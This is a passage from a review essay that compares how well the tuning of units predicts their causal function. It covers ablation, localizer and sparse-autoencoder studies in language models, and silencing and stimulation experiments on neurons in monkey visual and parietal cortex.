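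Hanna and colleagues looked for language mechanisms by using gradients to find the connections between a model's components that mattered most for each of ten tasks. They then checked that these connections alone preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. Five tasks concerned the form of language, such as making verbs agree with subjects, and five concerned its use, such as recalling a country's capital. If a model had a single network for linguistic form, the five form tasks should have shared many connections. Two form tasks typically shared 15% of the connections used by either task, compared with 11% for a form task and a use task. However, the connections for one form task supported other form tasks better than use tasks, which Hanna and colleagues take as a sign that some mechanisms may be shared.

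### Localizers for narrower abilities

Localizers have a mixed record on more specific abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units involved in reasoning and in theory of mind, the ability to work out what people believe. They selected reasoning units by comparing responses to hard and easy arithmetic, and theory-of-mind units by comparing responses to stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units caused the expected pattern of damage in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for theory of mind.

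Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on eleven language models and five models that also process images. They compared the effects of removing the top 1% of units, a random 1%, and the 1% with the lowest activation. Removing the top units did not do significantly more harm than removing the others. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the lowest-activation units did significantly more harm than removing either of the other groups. Removing the units from the arithmetic localizer also impaired theory of mind more than removing the theory-of-mind units did, on all three tests.

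The choice of contrast may explain part of this failure. A unit that represents digits might respond equally to 3 + 4 and to 347 + 589. It would then get a *t* near zero, although the model needs it for both sums. The theory-of-mind localizer also had only ten stories of each kind, so chance could have strongly affected the ranking. If the bottom of the ranking contains units that respond more to easy sums than to hard ones, it is less surprising that removing them makes the model worse at mathematics.

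Localizers did better on grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used half of the sentences for each grammatical phenomenon to select the top 1% of units. They then set those units to zero and tested whether the model still assigned higher probability to the grammatical sentences in the other half than to the ungrammatical ones. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. Two models, Gemma and Mistral, raised the average considerably, with losses of 20.91 and 12.72 points. The other five lost an average of 3.9 points, and one of them, DeepSeek, lost only 0.76.

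The advantage over random units also shrank when the researchers used what they call mean ablation, which replaced each unit's value with a single average over all units in all layers, not the unit's own mean. Ablating the selected units this way lowered performance by 7.88 points, compared with 5.82 for random units. In most of the models this average was almost zero, making the two kinds of ablation nearly the same, so most of the extra damage from random units probably came from the remaining models. A shared mean also does not resolve the objection about outliers, because an outlier would still end up far from its usual value.

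The reliability of the units' preferences did not predict their importance, since removing the units did not reduce performance more on phenomena for which the localizer found almost the same units in both halves of the sentences. The paper's main claim, that different kinds of grammatical agreement use the same units, is also based on the units' responses. The units selected for one kind of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for another kind, and by 6% to 8% with those for other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that further interventions are needed to determine how much the shared units matter for agreement.

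*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a larger effect in Llama-3 for neurons associated with parts of speech. Removing these neurons changed the part of speech for 22% of nouns, 37% of adverbs, 46% of verbs and 59% of adjectives. Removing random neurons changed fewer than 5% in each case.

### Neurons for the meanings of a word

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested neurons for selectivity to the senses of ambiguous words. Some neurons respond differently to a bank that lends money and the bank of a river, while others respond to the word "bank" in either sense. For each neuron, they divided the difference between its mean responses to the two senses by the standard deviation of its responses. They called neurons with a value above 2 sense-selective and active neurons with a value below 0.5 sense-blind.

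They then took equal numbers of neurons from each group and fixed each neuron at its own mean activity, which avoids the worst problems of zero ablation. The test covered 53 words in GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text.

| Neurons removed | Sentences with sense A | Sentences with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
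| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

This is a double dissociation, and it follows the neurons' preferences. Ait Hou and Hwa calculate that removing selective neurons was 6.6 times as specific to one sense as removing sense-blind ones. That figure is an average across the two senses, and the neurons for sense B had nearly four times as specific an effect as those for sense A. Removing selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as removing the other groups in models of up to 345 million parameters, but only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much in models of 12 to 13 billion.

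### Ranking neurons by activity or by effect

*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) is the closest parallel in language models to Lindsay and Miller's comparison of tuning with gradients. It ranked feed-forward neurons for Chinese and English twice, once by gradient times activation, which estimates a neuron's contribution to the model's loss, and once by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two languages. The researchers then set the top neurons to zero and measured how much the loss rose for new sentences in each language.

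With gradient times activation, removing the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models tested, but removing the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the Chinese neurons raised the loss for Chinese by 8.8 more than the loss for English. Removing the English neurons also raised the loss for Chinese more, by 4.2.

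Chinese may simply be more fragile in these models. Llama's figures would result if any such lesion raised the loss for Chinese by 6.5 more than the loss for English, and targeting a language raised its loss by a further 2.3 relative to the other. Adding the two measured effects, 8.8 and −4.2, cancels the fragility and leaves 4.6, which is twice the 2.3 due to targeting. This sum was significantly positive in all 17 models, so the neurons chosen for a language did have some specific importance for it.

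Wu and colleagues also ranked neurons by activity in nine of the models. Removing the neurons selected this way had a significantly selective effect in seven models for Chinese and in seven for English. The equal counts mean that the earlier asymmetry disappeared, although Wu and colleagues describe it as reversed. The result does not show that activity was the worse guide, because neurons chosen by activity caused selective damage to English in a larger share of models than neurons chosen by gradient times activation, although the sets of models differed. The two rankings evidently pick neurons with different effects, but it is hard to say how different, because the study compared lesions of whole groups, did not correlate the two scores across neurons, and tested each lesion on only twelve sentences per language.

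Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, found a much larger difference between the two approaches in LLaMA2-7B. They traced each prediction back through the network to calculate every neuron's relevance to it. They then selected neurons whose relevance was extreme for a few texts in the target language and near average for the rest, provided this pattern was weaker in the other languages. They compared these with neurons chosen by an existing method based on how often a neuron is active in each language. The table gives the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the language whose neurons they removed.

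| Neurons removed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Chosen by activity | 45.8% | 34.1% | 38.3% |
| Chosen by relevance | 34.8% | 33.1% | 22.3% |
| Random | 42.5% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the neurons chosen by activity did less harm than removing random ones in all three languages. This may be because a neuron specific to one language is usually inactive, so setting it to zero changes little. Choosing neurons by relevance worked far better for English and Vietnamese, but for Chinese it also did less harm than random removal. The Chinese result contradicts the paper's claim that its method beat both alternatives in every language.

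The neurons chosen by relevance were also not very specific to one language. Removing the English ones lowered accuracy by 11.0 points in English, 9.1 in Vietnamese and 6.7 in Chinese. Much of the method's success therefore came from finding neurons that matter in any language. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective for a language but not exclusive to it.

The two studies reached different conclusions about neurons chosen by activity, perhaps because they measured damage differently. The loss rises whenever the probability of the right word falls, whereas accuracy on multiple-choice questions changes only when the model picks a different answer.

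Wu and colleagues also tested single neurons selective for a concept, such as Paris. Holding one of these neurons at a high value made the model's text worse without introducing the concept, while adding a direction built from sentences about Paris made the model write about the city. The neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one model, the best neurons had a *d*′ of about 6 on the sentences used to find them, but only about 2 on new ones. Searching many thousands of neurons for the most selective will pick some whose scores are partly due to luck.

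### Features from sparse autoencoders

Because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers now study directions that they extract with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network trained to describe a model's activity as a combination of a few items from a long list:

$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

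Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activity for one token, and $\mathbf{a}$ is a longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ as close to $\mathbf{x}$ as possible while keeping $\mathbf{a}$ sparse. Each entry of $\mathbf{a}$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The encoder's weights determine when a feature is active, and they can differ from the decoder's weights, much as the readout weights can differ from the activation patterns in Haufe and colleagues' comparison.

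A feature has a tuning, which is the text that activates it, and a function, which is how the output changes when someone changes the feature's strength. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how well each matches the tokens that the feature's direction points to. They found those tokens by multiplying the direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activity into token scores, then keeping the twenty tokens with the highest scores.

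The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most which appear among these twenty. For the output score, they greatly increased the feature's strength while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience,". They took whichever of the twenty tokens now ranked highest and calculated

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

where *r* is the token's rank, *p* is its probability and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the rise in *P* compared with the unchanged model. In practice it is almost the same as the token's new probability. With a vocabulary of 256,000, even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996.

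One feature in layer 8 of their model was active on the word "primary" and pointed to forms of that word. Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was 0.000005. Strengthening it a little hardly changed the text, and strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". Another feature, in layer 22, pointed to forms of "hair". It had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at the right strength it made the model write fluent sentences that mentioned hair.

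Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern. Features in between scored low on both measures, and few features anywhere scored high on both.

In VGG-16, tuning became a better guide to function in layers closer to the output, and the language models seem to show the opposite. However, part of the separation between tuning and function in the language models comes from how the two scores are defined. Both scores use the same twenty tokens, but a language model reads one token and predicts the next, which is usually different. A feature that promotes "hair" may be active on a phrase such as "she brushed her long", because "hair" often follows it. This feature would have an input score of 0 even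 though its tuning is clear and sensible. A low input score shows that a feature does not respond to the words it promotes, which is a narrower finding than a mismatch between tuning and function.

### Choosing features for steering

Arad and colleagues used the scores to choose features for steering, which means changing a model's activity so that it writes about a chosen concept. They counted how often any of a feature's twenty tokens appeared in the model's text. The average count per text was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random did not change the average. Some gain was inevitable, because the output score already measures whether strengthening a feature makes its tokens more likely.

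The AxBench benchmark gives more independent evidence. Another language model judges whether a text includes the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. Arad and colleagues report in their abstract that choosing features by output score improved steering two- to threefold, but that figure compares their results with previously published AxBench scores. When they ran the benchmark themselves without choosing features, they got higher scores than the published ones, so the gain from choosing features was smaller.

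| Layer | Published score | Their own score, all features | Output score of at least 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

The gain over their own runs was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The final column also omits concepts whose features failed the test, so its concepts may be easier than those used to score rival methods. Simply asking the model to write about the concept scored about 1.07. Still, quickly measuring a feature's effect clearly helped to find useful features among candidates that a language model had labeled from the text that activates them.

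### Features whose effect depends on the context

Even a measured effect may not hold from one text to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma 2 in many different prompts and recorded how the scores of all the possible next tokens changed. They then calculated how well the changes agreed:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

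Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a unit vector in the direction of the output change for one prompt, and *n* is the number of prompts. *C* is 1 if removing the feature always changes the output in the same direction, and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. If the feature pushes the output one way in two of four prompts and the opposite way in the other two, *C* is −1/3.

Few features had one consistent effect. Removing a feature always takes away the same direction from the residual stream, but later layers process the change differently in each prompt, so the effect can vary. Features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, more often had effects confined to a few directions. Features active during tasks such as copying had effects scattered over the whole vocabulary.

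In the copying task, the prompt contains a sequence of random words followed by a word such as "enlarged", and later repeats the sequence. The model then has to answer "enlarged". A feature that helps with copying would raise the score of "enlarged" in this prompt and of some other word in the next, so no list of promoted words could describe what the feature does.

Hoang and colleagues had selected these features by their activity, taking every feature that was active on at least 90% of a task's examples and consistently active across different kinds of prompt. This gave between 4 and 78 features for each combination of task and autoencoder type. Removing them together lowered accuracy in all twelve combinations, always by more than removing other features that were active about as often and as strongly. In a task where the model had to learn which words went with which label, removing nine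 selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine comparison features left it at 93.6% on average. The comparison features cannot have been a perfect match, because any feature that was active as consistently would itself have been selected.

Activity was therefore a good way to find features that a task needed, but it did not show which words a feature would promote in a given prompt. The selection was based on how consistently a feature responded, without comparing its activity in these tasks with its activity in others. Most localizers instead select units by how much more they respond to one kind of input than to another.

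## Recording, silencing and stimulating neurons in monkeys

To study neurons' function in monkeys, physiologists record from them while the animal makes a decision, silence a small piece of tissue, or stimulate it with an electric current. Recording shows only whether a neuron's activity correlates with the decision. Silencing tests for necessity and stimulation tests for sufficiency, as ablating and driving units do in networks.

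In a common task, a monkey watches a patch of moving dots and reports their overall direction by looking at one of two targets. The task gets harder when more of the dots move at random. Many neurons in the motion area MT are tuned to the direction of motion. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements, behave more like a running tally of the evidence. Their firing rises gradually before the monkey looks at a target in their part of the visual field, and it rises faster when more of the dots move in the same direction.

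### Choice probability

When the motion is weak, a monkey's answer and a neuron's response both vary across trials with the same stimulus. Choice probability measures how well the neuron's variation predicts the answer. Suppose a neuron that prefers rightward motion fires 12, 15 and 20 spikes on three trials when the monkey answers "right", and 10, 14 and 16 on three trials when it answers "left". Pairing every trial in the first group with every trial in the second gives nine pairs. The response before a rightward answer is larger in six of them, so the choice probability is 6/9, or 0.67. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's variation does not predict the answer. A value below 0.5 means the neuron fires more when the monkey decides against the neuron's preferred direction.

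Britten, Newsome and colleagues (1996), in *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons*, found that the responses of MT neurons were related to the monkeys' choices. The relationship appeared within 50 milliseconds of the start of the neurons' response. It was modest for any one neuron, but stronger on average for neurons that were more sensitive to weak motion. The researchers concluded that monkeys probably base their decisions on the pooled signals of many MT neurons.

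If the decision depends on a neuron's activity, random variation in that activity should have some effect on the answer. But a neuron can also predict the answer without influencing it. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* gives a formula for a closely related measure, the choice correlation. This is the correlation between neuron *k*'s response and the readout's output when the stimulus stays the same:

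$$C_k = \frac{(\Sigma \mathbf{w})_k}{\sigma_k\sqrt{\mathbf{w}^\top \Sigma \mathbf{w}}}$$

Here $\mathbf{w}$ is the vector of readout weights, $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons' noise, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of neuron *k*'s noise. The numerator has the same form as the product that Haufe and colleagues used to turn weights into activation patterns. A choice correlation therefore resembles an activation pattern more than a weight, and a neuron with a weight of zero can have a large choice correlation.

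For example, suppose a readout sums 100 neurons with equal variance, and every pair has a noise correlation of 0.1. Each neuron then has a choice correlation of 0.33. A neuron that the readout ignores, but that has the same noise correlation with each of the 100, has a choice correlation of 0.30. If the animal answers "right" whenever the sum is above its average for that stimulus, the choice probabilities are 0.65 and 0.64, respectively. An experimenter would need a very large number of trials to tell the ignored neuron from those the readout uses.

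*A micro-pool model for decision-related signals in visual cortical areas* also concludes, from a theoretical analysis by Haefner and colleagues, that even a large choice probability gives more information about which other neurons a cell is connected to than about whether the cell takes part in the decision.

For a readout with the best possible weights, the formula becomes much simpler:

$$C_k = \frac{\vartheta}{\vartheta_k}$$

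$\vartheta_k$ is the discrimination threshold of neuron *k*, roughly the smallest difference between stimuli that its response alone could reveal, and $\vartheta$ is the animal's threshold. A neuron with a threshold ten times the animal's has a choice correlation of 0.1, which corresponds to a choice probability of about 0.545. The neurons' weights do not appear in this relation. If the brain reads its neurons well, sensitive neurons will predict choices better than insensitive ones, as Britten and colleagues found, whatever weight each neuron has.

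A neuron's weight can even have the opposite sign to its choice correlation. In an earlier example, two units both preferred toasters, their nuisances had a correlation of 0.8, and the best readout gave them weights of 0.6 and −0.3. If we treat the nuisance as noise, the second unit has a choice correlation of 0.45 and a choice probability of about 0.70 in favour of toasters. Yet raising only that unit's activity would push the decision away from toasters. Agreement between tuning and choice probability is therefore weak evidence about the direction of a neuron's influence.

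The decision may also influence the neuron through feedback from later areas, or an expected reward, a planned eye movement or some other factor may influence both.

### Tuning and choice in the same neurons

Purushothaman and Bradley (2005) recorded from MT while monkeys judged whether motion was slightly clockwise or anticlockwise of a reference direction. The neurons most closely related to the monkeys' choices preferred directions further to the side than those on the screen. The motion therefore fell on the steep part of their tuning curves, where a small change in direction changes the response most. The slopes of the tuning curves would have been a good guide to which neurons mattered, while ranking neurons by how strongly they responded would have picked out the wrong ones.

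A neuron's preferred stimulus is a better guide to its role in coarser tasks. *Defining the V5/MT neuronal pool for perceptual decisions* used rotating cylinders with an ambiguous direction of rotation, and compared choice probabilities for two orientations of the cylinder in 61 MT neurons. Every significant choice probability was above 0.5, meaning that those neurons fired more when the monkey's answer matched their preference. In *Functional links between sensory representations, choice activity, and sensorimotor associations*, Chang, Doudlah and colleagues (2020) had monkeys choose among eight orientations of a surface in depth. They found that parietal neurons with more robust tuning to three-dimensional orientation were more likely to carry signals related to the choice.

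Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki (2017), in *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons*, showed that some of this agreement could be an artefact. Monkeys judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead, based on a moving visual scene or actual movement of their bodies. The researchers recorded from the ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and from MSTd, an area next to MT that responds to visual and bodily signals of self-motion.

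A tuning curve measured during such a task mixes the effects of the stimulus and the choice, because the animal usually answers "right" when it is heading right. Suppose a neuron has a baseline rate of 20 spikes a second, which falls by 1 for each degree the heading moves to the right. The rate also rises by 5 when the monkey answers "right" and falls by 5 when it answers "left". If the monkey is correct 90% of the time for headings 2 degrees from straight ahead, the neuron's average rate is 22 for the rightward heading and 18 for the leftward one. The neuron appears to prefer rightward headings, although the heading alone makes it fire more for leftward ones. Its choice probability will be above 0.5, because the choice signal determined which heading counted as preferred.

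Zaidel and colleagues separated the two effects with a regression:

$$\text{firing rate} = \beta_{heading} \cdot \text{heading} + \beta_{choice} \cdot \text{choice} + C$$

The choice is +1 for "right" and −1 for "left", and *C* is a constant. They then calculated how strongly the firing rate varied with heading when the choice was held constant, and with choice when the heading was held constant. Choice signals were more common in VIP, and heading signals were more common in MSTd. In VIP, a neuron's response to heading did not predict whether it fired more for leftward or rightward choices. When the researchers simulated 300 neurons whose heading and choice signals were unrelated, the average choice probability was still 0.63.

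MSTd also showed no overall relationship between choice signals and tuning in most of the data, partly because it contains two kinds of cell. In 61 "congruent" cells, which preferred the same heading whether the information came from vision or from body movement, choice signals agreed with tuning. In 33 "opposite" cells, whose two preferences conflicted, choice signals in the visual task tended to go against visual tuning. Zaidel and colleagues suggest that the brain may read all of these cells according to their preference for body movement. If so, an experimenter who measured only visual tuning would misjudge how the opposite cells affect decisions.

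Lindsay and Miller cite this study and Purushothaman and Bradley's as evidence against inferring a neuron's causal role from its preferred stimulus, but neither study measured a causal role. Zaidel and colleagues think that the choice signals in VIP come from feedback. If so, the mismatch between those signals and the neurons' tuning is weak evidence about what VIP neurons contribute to the decision. The mismatch does not prove feedback, because a neuron that prefers left and has no effect on the decision would also show it if the neuron shared noise with influential neurons that prefer right.

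Levi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, raise a similar problem for MT, where the causal interpretation of choice probability once seemed safest. They changed which parts of a motion stimulus monkeys relied on most, and found components of MT activity that they could not explain by the brain reading motion signals from MT.

### Silencing MT and LIP

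Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether the brain area whose activity best predicts a decision is the one required to make it. They recorded from MT and LIP in monkeys judging the direction of motion, then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into one area at a time. Each injection silenced neurons within about 2.5 millimetres, and electrodes beside the injection site confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing.

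| Area | Mean choice probability | Sessions with silencing | Fall in sensitivity to motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 6 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 21 | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT severely impaired the monkeys' judgements, and moving the stimulus to a part of the visual field outside the silenced region restored them. Silencing LIP had no detectable effect on sensitivity or on the balance between the two answers. In another task, where monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the silenced area less often and made their eye movements to that side less accurate. This shows that the drug had worked and that the silenced LIP neurons contributed to behaviour.

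This result counts strongly against choice probability as a measure of function, but less so against tuning. The monkeys relied on MT neurons to judge motion, and these neurons are tuned to motion but only weakly related to choices. Zaidel and colleagues describe the same contrast between VIP and MSTd. Choice probabilities are higher in VIP than in MSTd, but earlier experiments found that silencing MSTd affected how well monkeys judged their heading, while silencing VIP did not.

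Katz and colleagues acknowledged that other areas might do the same work as LIP in parallel, so that silencing it does no harm. They also noted that they had placed one of the response targets, but never the motion, in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons covered.

In 2019, Yang Zhou and David Freedman instead had monkeys report the direction of motion by looking at a coloured spot, for example green for dots moving up and to the left and red for the opposite direction. The animals therefore had to interpret the motion before they could choose where to look. Silencing LIP impaired these decisions until the drug wore off. According to UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, Freedman's team believes the 2016 study found no effect because it examined only LIP's role in planning movements, whereas LIP matters more for interpreting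 what the animal sees.

In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) offered another explanation. They silenced about one and a half times as much tissue as the earlier studies had and followed the effect from trial to trial. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers used muscimol in three of the monkeys and, in the fourth, a virus that made the neurons sensitive to a silencing drug.

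All four monkeys at first avoided the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In the early trials of the sessions with a clear bias, they were right only about 60% of the time when that target was correct, and 80% to 100% of the time when the other one was. The bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys given muscimol, it also became weaker from one session to the next. But the recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. In a test at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred a treat on the unaffected side. Other neurons had apparently taken over LIP's part in the decision, but not its part in noticing the treat.

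Averaging over a long session would hide a bias that lasts only a few hundred trials. But this does not fully explain the 2016 result, because Katz and colleagues looked for signs of compensation within and across sessions and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the earlier injections missed many of the relevant neurons, which would have made the initial effect weaker and compensation faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous motion stimulus in the 2016 study gave monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. However, Katz and colleagues also found no impairment when they used the moving dots of earlier studies.

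The later work makes it hard to argue that LIP plays no part in these decisions, but its role remains unclear. In Jeurissen and colleagues' experiment, silencing LIP consistently biased choices to one side, but its effect on sensitivity varied between animals. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) contrasts LIP with the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements. Silencing the superior colliculus made monkeys behave as if they needed more evidence before answering, which silencing LIP had not done.

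Compensation also occurs in MT. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (Fetsch, Odean and colleagues, 2018) found that suppressing a small part of MT with light biased monkeys' judgements only briefly. Jeurissen and colleagues say this compensation happened within a single trial, even faster than the compensation they saw.

### Choice signals that survive silencing

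Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, silenced neurons to find out where choice signals come from. They recorded from MT in two monkeys that judged motion, and from V4 in two that judged whether a pattern was circular or radial. They measured local field potentials, voltage fluctuations that reflect the combined activity of many cells and the input they receive. Muscimol stopped the neurons from firing, but weaker fluctuations continued because signals still arrived from elsewhere.

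Silencing each area made the monkeys worse at the task that suited its tuning. With stimuli of matched difficulty, the average choice probability for fast fluctuations (70 to 150 cycles per second) fell from 0.521 before silencing to 0.501 after, which is no better than chance. For slower fluctuations (30 to 70 cycles per second), it hardly changed, from 0.526 to 0.521.

The slower signal still predicted the animals' choices when the local neurons could not send output to the rest of the brain, so it could not have influenced the decision through them and must have reflected input related to the decision. The loss of the faster signal is less conclusive. Hou and colleagues consider it consistent with a causal role, but any signal that depends on local firing would disappear when the firing stops, whether or not it had contributed to the decision. All these choice probabilities are also very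 close to 0.5.

### Driving clusters of neurons

The best evidence that neurons' effects match their tuning comes from stimulation. Salzman, Britten and Newsome (1990) passed small currents through an electrode in MT while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Neighbouring neurons in MT tend to prefer similar directions, so the current activated a cluster with roughly the same tuning. The monkeys' judgements shifted towards the direction that the cluster preferred. DeAngelis, Cumming and Newsome (1998) similarly found that stimulating clusters tuned to binocular disparity shifted monkeys' judgements of depth in the direction predicted by the neurons' preferred disparity.

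Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) also measured how long monkeys took to decide. Stimulating MT made the monkeys choose the neurons' preferred direction more often and more quickly, and the opposite direction more slowly. The researchers concluded that the brain accumulates the difference in activity between neurons with opposite preferences, and decides when the total reaches a certain size. In such a readout, neurons that prefer rightward motion have positive weights for "right" and neurons that prefer leftward motion have negative weights, so each group's weights match its tuning.

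The match need not hold for every neuron in a group. A current that activates all the neurons around the electrode tip, like stimulating whole groups of units in Topo-Omni, cannot reveal a single neuron that pushes the decision against its own preference.

Stimulation can also affect connected areas, because the current activates fibres that enter and leave the site. Katz and colleagues raise this possibility about an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP slightly biased monkeys' decisions about motion. If stimulation acts through other areas, it can change a decision even when silencing the stimulated site has little effect.

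### Face and object cortex

Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, respond to complex shapes. Those that respond more to faces than to other objects form clusters called face patches, which make good targets for silencing and stimulation.

Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006) had monkeys judge whether noisy images showed a face or something else. Stimulating face-selective sites strongly biased the animals towards answering "face", while stimulating other sites did not. The effect depended on how selective the site was and on the size of the cluster of face-selective neurons. Sadagopan, Zarco and Freiwald (2017), in *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, silenced one face patch by injecting a drug. This made monkeys worse at finding faces in natural scenes, but not at finding bodies or objects. Silencing tissue outside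 the patch did not impair face detection.

Both experiments tested whether an animal can detect a face, which is close to what defines a face cell. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, tested whether the same cells help an animal tell faces apart. Two monkeys learned to report whether a computer-generated face was male or female. The researchers had used a virus to make some of the monkeys' neurons sensitive to light, and could then suppress a region about a millimetre across by shining a laser into it for a fifth of a second.

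Suppressing face-selective sites lowered accuracy by an average of 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, the side these neurons mainly respond to. Suppressing less selective sites lowered it by 0.35 points, which was not significant. The small effect is unsurprising because the laser removed only about a third of the visually evoked spikes at a typical site, and only within a tiny region. Larger injections of muscimol confirmed the main result.

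Across 16 regions, accuracy fell more when the laser suppressed a more face-selective region (correlation magnitude 0.57). The loss correlated about as strongly (0.60) with how well a region's neurons could distinguish male from female faces. Afraz and colleagues had proposed that a task depends on whichever regions contain the most easily readable information about it, regardless of how well those regions detect faces. With so few regions and such similar correlations, the experiment could not separate this idea from the simpler one that face cells support all tasks involving faces.

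The correlation is about twice the highest that Lado and Dobs found between a feature map's face selectivity and its importance for identifying people in a network. But each region's selectivity was averaged over a median of nine recording sites, and each suppression affected all the light-sensitive neurons nearby. Both kinds of averaging hide mismatches between the tuning and function of individual cells, so the higher correlation does not show that tuning predicts function better for single neurons in monkeys than for single units in networks.

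Rajalingham and DiCarlo (2019) extended the method to ordinary objects. They silenced millimetre-sized regions of inferior temporal cortex while monkeys performed several interleaved tests that each required telling two objects apart. Silencing a region impaired some tests more than others, and the pattern of impairment differed between regions but was similar for nearby ones. How well a region's neurons distinguished the two objects in a test predicted how much performance on that test fell when the region was silenced. This measure is more specific than a region's preferred category, because it compares responses to the two objects the animal has to distinguish.

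Stimulating a face patch can alter the perception of some objects as well as faces. Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, stimulated face patches while monkeys judged whether two pictures shown one after the other were the same. Stimulation strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces, provided the electrode was in the centre of a patch. It did not affect their perception of many other objects, but it did affect their perception of some whose shape is compatible with a face, such as apples, and of some abstract images that look slightly like faces, such as cartoon houses.

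Stimulation even altered the perception of some objects that did not activate the stimulated patch, an effect that could not have been predicted from the patch's tuning. This does not show that the patch normally helps the animal see those objects, because the current created activity that the objects would never have produced. Researchers would have to silence the patch to find out whether it is needed to see apples.

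Work by Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023) may explain the effect on apples. They recorded from sites in and around face patches while monkeys viewed hundreds of non-face objects. A site's responses to these objects predicted how face-selective it was, and networks trained to recognize objects in general accounted for this relationship better than a network trained only on faces. Vinken and colleagues argue that face cells encode general visual features that are common in faces, and that describing such a cell by its best stimulus is misleading. If they are right, stimulating the cells should also affect the perception of other objects with those features. However, they only recorded responses, so the study does not establish the cells' function.

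The effect of silencing face cells also depends on the behaviour researchers measure. In *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024), silencing face cells changed how monkeys moved their eyes over a face they were already looking at, but not how they found faces at the edge of their vision. The researchers had not silenced all the face cells, even in one hemisphere, and they suggest that the remaining ones may have been enough to find faces.

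### Clusters and single cells

In MT and the face patches, a cluster's tuning usually predicts which judgements will change when researchers stimulate or silence it, and stimulation usually shifts those judgements toward the cluster's preferred stimulus. The main exceptions involve objects outside the preferred category and areas such as LIP, where the response itself is related to the decision. Tuning is a less reliable guide to the function of single units in image classifiers.

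The comparison is unfair, though, because a laser that affects a millimetre of cortex, or an injection that silences several millimetres, reaches thousands of neurons. These experiments should be compared with the group lesions in networks, where selectivity also predicted damage well. The example of 400 face units showed that a group can reliably support what its members prefer even if a quarter of them do the opposite. Most experiments on monkeys would therefore give the same result whether tuning and function agreed in nearly every neuron or only on average.

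Recordings examine single cells, but choice probability cannot establish how much a cell influences the animal's choice, because it also depends on shared noise and feedback. Physiologists therefore have causal evidence about clusters of neurons but only correlational evidence about single cells. None of these studies measured the influence of each neuron separately, as Lindsay and Miller did for each feature map in VGG-16.

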